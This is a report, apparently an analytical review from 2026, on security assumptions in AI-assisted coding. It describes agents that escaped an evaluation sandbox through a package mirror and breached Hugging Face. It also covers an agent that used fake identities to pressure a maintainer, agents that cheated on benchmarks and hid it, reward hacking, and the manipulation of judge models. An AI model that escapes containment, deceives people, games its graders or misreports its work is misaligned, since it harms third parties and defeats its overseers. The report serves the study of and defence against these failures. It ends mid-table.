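In the original measurement, Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models.

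In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. Commercial models had therefore improved little, while DeepSeek V3.2, the open-weight model tested, had caught up with them at 4.8%. Stronger models released since may do better. Agents that can search the registry before answering should also make fewer of these errors, but Churilov did not test any.

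Invented package names are easy to miscount because a module and the package that supplies it can have different names. For example, a correct Python program may import a module called yaml from a package called PyYAML. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted such module names as errors and relied on outdated lists of packages. Excluding these names and checking the rest against the live registries lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

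All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of all five models, although the registries' rules block some of the names.

Few people seem to have tried to register the package names that models invent. Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 had an owner about six months later. One of those packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers out. The list of 104 names was accidentally public for most of this period, and one of them gained an owner, about the same rate as for unpublished names. The comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect of publishing the names.

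Checking that a package exists before installing it is not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a developer's own machine and found that half of the package names the models got wrong already existed on PyPI as poor-quality packages or lookalikes. Churilov's models also suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malicious packages.

The assumption that packages named by a model exist is graded "shown on a live system by researchers" because Churilov obtained invented package names from commercial models in public use. Churilov does not report anyone installing malware on a model's advice.

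### Security flaws in generated code

Most packages that models name are real, so ordinary security flaws are probably a more common problem. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) tested whether models write more of these flaws than people do. They took 787,562 functions (small units of a program) from public repositories and had three models write each one from its written description. They then ran Semgrep, a tool that looks for patterns associated with security flaws, on both the human and the generated versions. The table shows the share of functions in which it found at least one such pattern.

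| Who wrote the functions | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| OpenAI models | 8.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

In Python and Java, Semgrep flagged the models' code more often than human code, although Qwen nearly matched people in Python. In C, the rates were closer and people wrote more of the serious flaws, mostly memory-handling errors. But the human C functions were more than twice as long on average. Based on approximate line counts, people had about 1.8 serious findings per thousand lines, compared with 1.5 for the OpenAI model, 1.9 for Qwen and 5.8 for DeepSeek.

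The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human functions came from published projects, where other people may already have corrected them, while the models wrote first drafts without seeing the rest of the program. The models are also old now. Improta and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and Semgrep flagged about a third of its answers, but the researchers had chosen tasks that tend to produce problems.

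Agents did better in real projects. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for risky patterns, such as passwords left in the code. These appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's, possibly because people gave the agents small, well-defined tasks. Results varied widely between agents. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its changes were much longer than the others, which gave more room for flaws. Developers reverted 6.1% of changes from OpenAI's Codex within 90 days, 11.5% of human changes, and 14.5% of changes from Devin, another agent.

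Other figures are hard to compare because they count different things. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, found an identifiable weakness in 12.1% of the AI-generated files they collected from GitHub, but a whole file has more room for flaws than a single function. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) traced a set of vulnerabilities and attributes more than 75% of them to people. Whether this reflects well on models depends on how much of the code they wrote. If models wrote only a tenth of the code but introduced a fifth of the vulnerabilities, for example, their code would be more prone to vulnerabilities than people's.

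Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56% for more than 100 models over four years, with no improvement. The best model in its 2026 tests, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Veracode sells tools for finding security flaws. Its figures would be easier to interpret alongside the pass rate of human programmers on the same tasks.

Models can repeat a type of vulnerability they have already fixed. In *PRECEPT* (2026), agents did this in 26.7% of later cases. Giving them written principles that were updated as they worked reduced the rate to 11.5%.

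On this evidence, models are not clearly worse than people in general. But even if a model's pull request is no more likely to contain a flaw than a person's, doubling the number of pull requests doubles the number of flaws that somebody has to find.

### Tests that miss the problem

If the same model writes a program and its tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. Suppose a company that sells billing software asks a model to let customers download their invoices. The model writes code that returns whichever invoice a customer requests, and a test that confirms a customer can download invoice 1042. The test passes, but neither the code nor the test checks whether the invoice belongs to that customer.

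*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) suggests that such gaps are common. It tested six leading models on 450 programming tasks that described only what the software should do. The models' code usually worked but was rarely secure.

A model may also tamper with the tests. Bodkin and colleagues cite 2025 research by Baker and colleagues in which models faked their way past failing tests, a form of reward hacking. Training can encourage this if it rewards the model whenever the tests pass. On this evidence, the assumption that a model's tests check what they claim to is graded "shown only in the laboratory". Developers can reduce the risk by writing the most important tests themselves and preventing the model from changing them.

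### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, an AI agent in a test run by the British government's AI Security Institute offered harmful code to an unrelated open-source project (*Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*, 2026). The institute was measuring how well models could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. It had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off the filters that normally block misuse.

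The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, the agent used several invented identities to pressure a maintainer of the project to accept its code. The maintainer read the change and rejected it. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance.

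Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and the institute believes the agent was still trying to solve its challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible within the intended limits, but the agent behaved similarly in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

The institute warns that it saw only a few events, under very specific conditions, and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. It also does not know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of its 43 runs, but this is not a reliable rate because most of the actions belonged to one connected effort. The runs were also not independent, since agents in later runs found and reused material that an earlier one had left on GitHub. No agent broke out of its sandbox, and the case is separate from the OpenAI evaluation incident of the same month.

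There was no outside attacker, but the agent acted against real people who had not agreed to take part. The incident therefore counts as "broken in an incident" for the assumption that a model offers harmful code only if someone wants it to. It did not break the assumption that a reviewer will notice a problem.

### How much code people still read

Many companies now rely less on the kind of human review that stopped the agent. At a company studied by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Most of the other human reviews were approvals without comment.

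Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in the public repositories of AI developers and of larger organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. A fall this large suggests that reviewers are reading less carefully, although they can read carefully without commenting. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

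In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review. Maintainers may be warier of agents when security is involved. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), they accepted 61.5% of agents' security-related pull requests and 79.2% of people's. The researchers attribute the gap to closer scrutiny, although worse code could also explain part of it.

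Bodkin and colleagues propose regular "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without help from AI. If those people could not, the company would have to stop developing the work until someone understood it.

### Review by another model

A model can review every code change, even when people cannot keep up. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company uses a team of agents to review nearly every pull request, and that the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Past failures are a better measure, because more comments do not necessarily mean more flaws found. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.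 That would have been valuable, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through.

Those bugs reached a product in real use without an attacker's help, so the closest grade for the assumption that a reviewer will notice a problem is "shown on a live system by researchers".

Often, only other agents review an agent's code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, of the agent-written pull requests that received any review, 57.6% were reviewed only by agents and 8.1% only by people. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the developers it studied used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, but the results did not suggest that AI review removed the difficulty of keeping up with the volume of code.

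A second model helps less if it tends to miss the same mistakes that the first one makes. The chance that a change contains a flaw that gets past review is

P(flaw survives) = P(writer makes it) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the writer made it)

Suppose one model writes code and another reviews it. If the writer puts a flaw in 10% of changes and the reviewer misses 20% of those flaws, 2% of changes remain flawed. If the two models share blind spots and the reviewer misses 60% of the flaws, 6% of changes remain flawed. Testing the reviewer on flaws from other sources would not reveal the higher miss rate.

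The package names that models invented in Churilov's study are good evidence that models share errors. On average, two models shared about 22% of the names that either had invented, and DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 34%. A model could invent an almost unlimited number of names, so unrelated models should hardly ever invent the same one. Churilov suggests that models may learn the same mistakes from the same tutorials and documentation. A model reviewing code may therefore miss an invented name that it would have invented itself.

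Choosing a reviewer from a different company might help, but the evidence is mixed. In *Names Can Hurt*, passing the remaining failures to a second model from the same family fixed only 16.5% of them. But Churilov found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared only 18% of their invented names, less than almost any other pair.

An attacker can also make both models fail together. If hidden text in a project causes one model to write insecure code, the reviewing model may read the same text and approve the result. Hidden text cannot influence a registry lookup or a scanner such as Semgrep in this way, but these tools find only the kinds of problem that someone has written a rule for.

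## Evaluation sandboxes and the services they can reach

The AI Security Institute gave its agents open internet access in its July 2026 test. OpenAI did not intend to do so in its tests that month, but its sandbox could reach a service connected to the internet.

### How an agent takes a test

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of hacking ability with 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers had already fixed. Each task gives the agent an old version of a program and an input that triggers the flaw. The agent has to turn the flaw into a working attack on a separate target and retrieve a secret value, called a flag, that should be inaccessible without such an attack.

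The sandbox is a container with its own files and programs. A testing program gives the agent its task, runs the commands the agent requests and returns their output until the agent finishes or runs out of time. In the main published experiments, each agent had four processor cores, 8 GB of memory and two hours per task.

Agents often need software that the container does not include, such as a tool for compiling or examining a program. Wang and colleagues therefore let their agents install packages from PyPI and Ubuntu's package collection, and download the tools for building one of the target programs. A proxy, a program that passes on network requests, blocked every other outside address, partly for security and partly to stop agents from looking up answers on the web. Willison calls this kind of arrangement a common pattern.

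OpenAI used a package mirror, an internal service that supplies copies of public packages. When a container requests a package, the mirror returns its stored copy if it has one. Otherwise it downloads the package from the public registry, stores it and passes it on. The mirror therefore needs access to the registry, even though the container never contacts it.

The mirror is at a trust boundary because it can reach the internet and the container should not be able to. Developers who rely on this design assume that requests from inside the sandbox are ordinary requests for packages. That is usually true of an installer, which requests only the packages on its list. But an agent can send any request, and a hacking test encourages it to look for ones that a program will mishandle.

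### How agents reached the internet through the mirror

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible for the incident, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and said network access was limited to installing packages.

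The mirror ran on Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted itself. Flaws that neither company knew about let agents use the mirror's internet connection for requests unrelated to installing software. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents reached the public internet this way on 8 July.

Many test and training runs used the same mirror, and until early July they shared a login for it. Containers also trusted what the mirror sent back, so an agent that compromised the mirror could affect other runs. Starting on 9 July, an agent worked on replacing the mirror's copy of a benchmark's container image with its own version, and succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run had used the altered copy. The attack on Cursor's marketplace three months later exploited the same kind of trust in a stored copy.

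The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, some of whose tasks may be impossible, and inferred that Hugging Face might host those answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most agents had already found their flags by cheating. They kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had found the flags. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

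### What Hugging Face's dataset service trusted

Hugging Face runs a service that opens uploaded datasets and can display their first few rows. Programs called workers do this on the company's production machines. The service treated uploaded datasets as if they contained only data, but datasets, like model files, can also contain instructions.

On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a worker to disclose its secrets, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Later that day, another dataset caused a worker to run an agent's commands. The agents used valid credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public to upload the datasets.

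By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken full control of at least one production machine, copied some private data, and put parts of that data in public repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 events in the attack log.

The damage spread because other internal systems accepted credentials that the agents could obtain from the workers. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code in one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* recommends giving workers short-lived credentials with few permissions and separating the workers from the systems that control other machines. An attacker might still take over a worker with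 a malicious dataset, but would gain much less from it.

### What the companies found unaffected

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and apps on its site. It also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. An altered copy of a popular model could have reached thousands of developers who build on it. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or the operation of its products.

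*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that some of these findings are limited. Hugging Face found that no unauthorised package had shipped, but the agents could still have had the access to make changes. OpenAI's technical report later showed that they had such access. On 13 July an agent modified a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed a change there. The proposal was closed without being merged, so the change never reached a product.

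The agents also used accounts at other companies. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI counted four such accounts, each on a different service. The agents had entered all of them with credentials that were already public. They used one to relay their traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 19 July, six days after the main intrusion, OpenAI's security tools flagged separate activity inside OpenAI's research systems. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. It contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the intrusion. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July.

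The assumptions that requests to the mirror are ordinary and that uploaded datasets contain only data are both graded "broken in an incident". As in the AI Security Institute's case, the lack of a human attacker does not lower the grade, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

### Warnings before July

Other agents had tried to reach the internet before the ones that reached it on 8 July. On 8 May an agent in an OpenAI training run received a task that depended on online files, although its container had no internet access. It tried to reach the files through the mirror and failed. Other agents succeeded on 26 May. On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the mirror.

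OpenAI pieced together much of this history afterwards, but its staff noticed some of it at the time.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents misusing the mirror and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders handling the July outage did not recognise the full significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged an agent's activity on the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
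| 5 July | The mirror had failed under heavy use, and responders found that someone had administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the mirror and fixed the known flaw; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |

OpenAI says that it did not yet understand what the earlier events meant for containing its models, and that in hindsight it should have responded to some of those events sooner. The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend, because by then responders knew that an agent was using the mirror to reach other parts of the network. Staff may have found the unusual network activity less alarming because it came from a hacking test, and assumed that the agent was only doing what the test asked.

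The July repairs were more thorough. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs, restricted the requests agents could send and reported the flaw to JFrog. But the rebuilt mirror still connected the sandbox to the internet, and agents found another way through it less than two days after it came online.

OpenAI also did not run one of its main safeguards on these evaluations, the automated monitors it already used to check the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well they would detect a different incident.

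### What the two companies changed

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It also placed stricter limits on what can run on its clusters. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face now aims to alert a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym and removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes. Its technical report describes a new design in which high-risk code runs in virtual machines, which isolate it more completely from the host computer than containers do. Each virtual machine has two independent sets of network controls around it, so a flaw in one set should not be enough to let an agent out.

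The new rules prohibit high-risk runs from having any route to the internet, even indirectly through another service. These runs may still use a service that supplies cached web content where a task requires it. That service will need careful monitoring, because in May, agents in a different research run created a Hugging Face repository with other people's credentials through an OpenAI service that provided controlled web access. Replacing the mirror with another shared service would only apply the same assumption to the new service.

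A mirror with a fixed set of packages and no internet connection would be safer, but a test would fail if it needed a package that nobody had thought to include. Developers would then have to work out whether the model was unable to solve the task or a package was missing.

OpenAI now also requires staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, if the alert on 27 June had received the highest rating, the staff on duty would have needed evidence that the agent's activity was harmless before letting the test continue. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

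JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues instead that the speed of repairs is now the most important factor in security. The company released fixes for the flaws and says OpenAI was running a fully patched system within two days of the first security event. But quick repairs did not keep the agents in. JFrog also advises developers to assume that an agent will find and use anything it can reach, which fits the events better.

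### New capabilities or an old failure of isolation

OpenAI and its critics emphasise different causes. OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" involving state-of-the-art capabilities, and its later technical report describes the breach as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. trackr.live's title instead calls it a flaw in a dataset pipeline "wearing an AI costume". *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* similarly argues that the model alone is a weak explanation, because permissions, tools and security controls also determine what an agent can do.

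Some people dismissed OpenAI's account as marketing. Willison replied that Hugging Face would then have to be part of the deception. This is a strong objection, since Hugging Face had reported an attack to the police before OpenAI said anything. OpenAI released few details at first. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted OpenAI's brief update with Hugging Face's 23-page report. OpenAI published its own detailed account four weeks later, after the security company CrowdStrike had helped validate its main findings.

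The record supports OpenAI's claim that its models showed unusual ability. Without human direction, the models found previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI says they did this without access to the source code. They also found a new way out soon after OpenAI had closed an earlier one. A sandbox that had been adequate for weaker models did not hold these.

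But the attack also took an enormous amount of computing. JFrog puts the full chain of events at 3 million hours on graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, which is about four months on a thousand of them. Few attackers could afford this today, although OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

The models' behaviour also depended on how OpenAI set them up. In experiments after the incident that OpenAI describes as preliminary, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI gives its customers. Even if the result holds, a hacking test has to measure what a model can do when it tries, so the developer cannot rely on the model's restraint to keep it inside the sandbox.

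The critics are right that both companies made familiar mistakes. OpenAI connected an untrusted program to a service with internet access and let many runs share a login. Hugging Face opened strangers' files on machines from which an intruder could reach valuable credentials. Security engineers had known for years how to limit both risks, and many of the changes the companies announced are standard isolation measures. OpenAI concludes in its report that isolation, strong authentication and giving each program as few permissions as possible "remain as vital as ever".

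The critics' explanation is more useful for designing a sandbox, because a designer can remove a connection but cannot know in advance which flaws a model will find. trackr.live similarly recommends protections that do not depend on the particular bugs. OpenAI's explanation is more useful for deciding how urgent the work is. A developer may have run tests through the same kind of mirror for years without trouble, but with models that were worse at finding a way out.

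## Benchmarks and graders that trust what they score

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. A better sandbox would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have made the agents' scores accurate. An accurate score also requires secret answers, tasks that make sense, and a grader that distinguishes real solutions from fake ones.

### How a benchmark produces a score

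SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, takes its tasks from bug reports that developers had resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the project's code from before the fix, and submits a change. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model cannot see, and the change has to pass all of them. The first set failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. The second set passed both before and after, and checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. In 2024 OpenAI asked experts to review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified.

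When developers can't tell whether a submission is correct by running it, they often use a judge model, which reads the task and the submission and gives a verdict. Judge models can assess more kinds of behaviour than test programs, but *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) warns that they are inconsistent and tend to give agents undeserved credit.

Developers who rely on either kind of grader make three benign-input assumptions: that the model cannot get hold of the answer, that it can solve the task as intended, and that the submission will not act on the grader.

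### Answers that models saw in training

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers. Unlike the poisoning of pretraining text, it doesn't require an attacker. For example, SWE-bench's bug reports and fixes are on public websites, and developers train models on text from those sites.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. They gave another model, GPT-5, the details of each task and up to 15 turns to draw out what the tested model remembered. A separate model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away. All three tested models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks.

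This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. A better clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the setting and the software version that had introduced it.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. The same search found fewer and milder cases of contamination in that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

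### Answers within reach during the test

A model that has never seen the answer may still find it during the test. In some copies of SWE-bench, the project's version history included code changes made after the bug report, so an agent could read the human fix.

In late 2025 NIST published the results of a search of its test logs for this kind of cheating. Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in SWE-bench Verified projects, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on. OpenAI's o3 found newer versions of the code online in two of 498 tasks. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 used published solutions three times and o3 once. NIST also found that someone had accidentally left a Cybench answer in a configuration file that agents could read.

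Newer models look up answers much more often. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes Cursor's audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the version history. Of the attempts that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Cursor used copies of the benchmark made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later version history.

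SWE-bench Pro may therefore be less affected by answers learned in training but still give inflated scores when agents can search the web. Other kinds of benchmark can also give inflated scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating when the prompt did not forbid it. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

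### Tasks that a model cannot solve as written

OpenAI also examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, even though experts had already screened the benchmark.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one test required a particular function name that the task description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

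The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected because o3 found them difficult. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. If a model needed inside knowledge to pass those, it could score at most 83.6% without it. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, leaving little room for real improvement. The estimate is rough because some of the flawed problems may have been very hard but not impossible.

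Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers to review code that models wrote for SWE-bench Verified, along with the original human fixes. The maintainers would have rejected many of the models' changes that had passed the tests.

An impossible task can also lead an agent to do something harmful. In its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in messages they left for each other in the package mirror. Some of the 198 may be very difficult rather than impossible, but OpenAI considers them a significant reason why agents began probing the sandbox.

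*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a similar case there. Staff had accidentally made a hacking test impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

### Why errors matter more in training

If a grader makes an error in a test, people can correct the score later. In reinforcement learning, the score is also the reward, so a score that is wrongly high trains the model to repeat the behavior that received it.

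Suppose a developer trains a model only on attempts that pass, and the model then uses each method as often as it appeared among those attempts. If o₀ is the starting ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts, the ratio after k rounds of training is

o_k = o₀ × (p_s / p_h)^k

where p_s and p_h are the chances that a shortcut and an honest attempt will pass. If shortcuts always pass, honest attempts pass 20% of the time, and the model starts by taking a shortcut once in every 100 attempts, shortcuts make up about 5% of attempts after one round, 20% after two, 56% after three and 86% after four. On an impossible task p_h is zero, so every attempt the model learns from is a shortcut. Real training methods are more complicated, but they also make rewarded behaviour more likely.

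OpenAI found flawed tasks of this kind in the training of the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent exploited a weakness in the setup to reach the hidden library, copied it and received a reward. In another, a social media post had to show a particular time, but the agent's tools could not set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, used them to change the time and was also rewarded.

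OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Probing of the surrounding systems also became more common in one of those runs. OpenAI did not report a comparison run with the flawed tasks removed, so the review cannot show how much of the rise those tasks caused. The company says faults in its systems and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every task works as intended. It also points out that users sometimes want a model to find a shortcut, so developers cannot simply penalise all shortcuts.

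These failures happened in real training runs, against OpenAI's intentions, and rewarded behaviour that a model later used against another company. Two assumptions therefore get the grade "broken in an incident": that the answer is out of reach, and that the task can be solved as intended.

### Submissions that act on the grader

A test program often has to run code that the agent wrote, or read files that the agent could change. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, found that many ran the agent and the grader in the same environment. Some treated the agent's output as proof of success, and others left the correct answers where the agent could read them.

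*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers built to exploit the graders of eight benchmarks. The agent scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on the seventh and 73% on the eighth, without solving a single task. Developers use these benchmarks to compare leading models, so the assumption that a submission will not act on a test program gets the grade "shown on a live system by researchers". The researchers did not show that any published score came from such an attack.

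Ordinary agents sometimes pass tests without doing the task as intended. NIST found that o4-mini passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with code that satisfied the tests but did not properly fix the bug. In another benchmark, agents had to exploit a known flaw in a server and prove it by causing a particular effect, but several models caused the effect without using the flaw.

During the ExploitGym runs, OpenAI's agents altered their records and planted code where the grader ran, trying to hide how they had found their answers. The alterations did not affect the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors used. OpenAI saw little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

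A submission can influence a judge model without any code, because the judge reads text that the agent wrote. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an agent has completed a task. It changed only the agent's written reasoning, not its actions, and measured how often each judge passed a failed attempt. When the reasoning claimed progress the agent had not made, this error rate rose by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, and exceeded 50% for GLM-4.1V and Qwen-2.5-72B. Reasoning that only made the agent sound more competent raised the rate by 5 to 10 points.

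Other judges were affected less. Altering the reasoning to blame the environment for problems raised Claude Sonnet 4's error rate by 7.8 points, or about half, which implies an increase from roughly 16% to 23%. The judges had performed similarly on the unaltered reasoning, so a developer could not have identified the more vulnerable ones from their ordinary accuracy.

Newer judges have related weaknesses. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), adding fake citations to answers changed about 30% of the verdicts of each judge that wrote out its response, including a Claude Opus model that reasoned first. Two other models had checked that the edits didn't change the substance of the answers. A small model built to choose between answers directly did somewhat better, changing 17% to 25% of its verdicts. The judges were much better at noticing bad arguments. When a fallacy was inserted into the better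 answer, the Opus model detected it 93% of the time.

The researchers altered the text themselves in both studies, so the evidence that a submission can sway a judge model comes only from the laboratory.

### How often current agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched the most recent comparison of models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table shows some of the results for the 20 models tested.

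| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may not mean much, because the uncertainty ranges can be wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

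Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, as well as tampering with the scorer. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The rates therefore describe how agents behave when a shortcut is available, not what share of a model's published benchmark scores is undeserved, which also depends on how easy each benchmark is to cheat. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

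Asking the models whether they cheated would not produce a reliable figure. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on hacking tasks and that most would not admit to cheating when asked. According to AISI, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which suggests to AISI that training methods matter more than ability.

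### Remedies and their measured effects

Hiding the tests is not enough if the answers are public, as SWE-bench shows. A stronger safeguard is to write new tasks and keep them private, as Gray Swan does. This should prevent contamination as long as nobody leaks the tasks, but outsiders then can't check whether the tasks are fair.

Cursor measured how cutting off access to answers affected scores. It removed each project's version history until it scored the attempt, and blocked network access except to approved package registries. The table shows scores before and after these changes on SWE-bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages.

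| Benchmark and model | Normal setup | Restricted setup |
|---|---|---|
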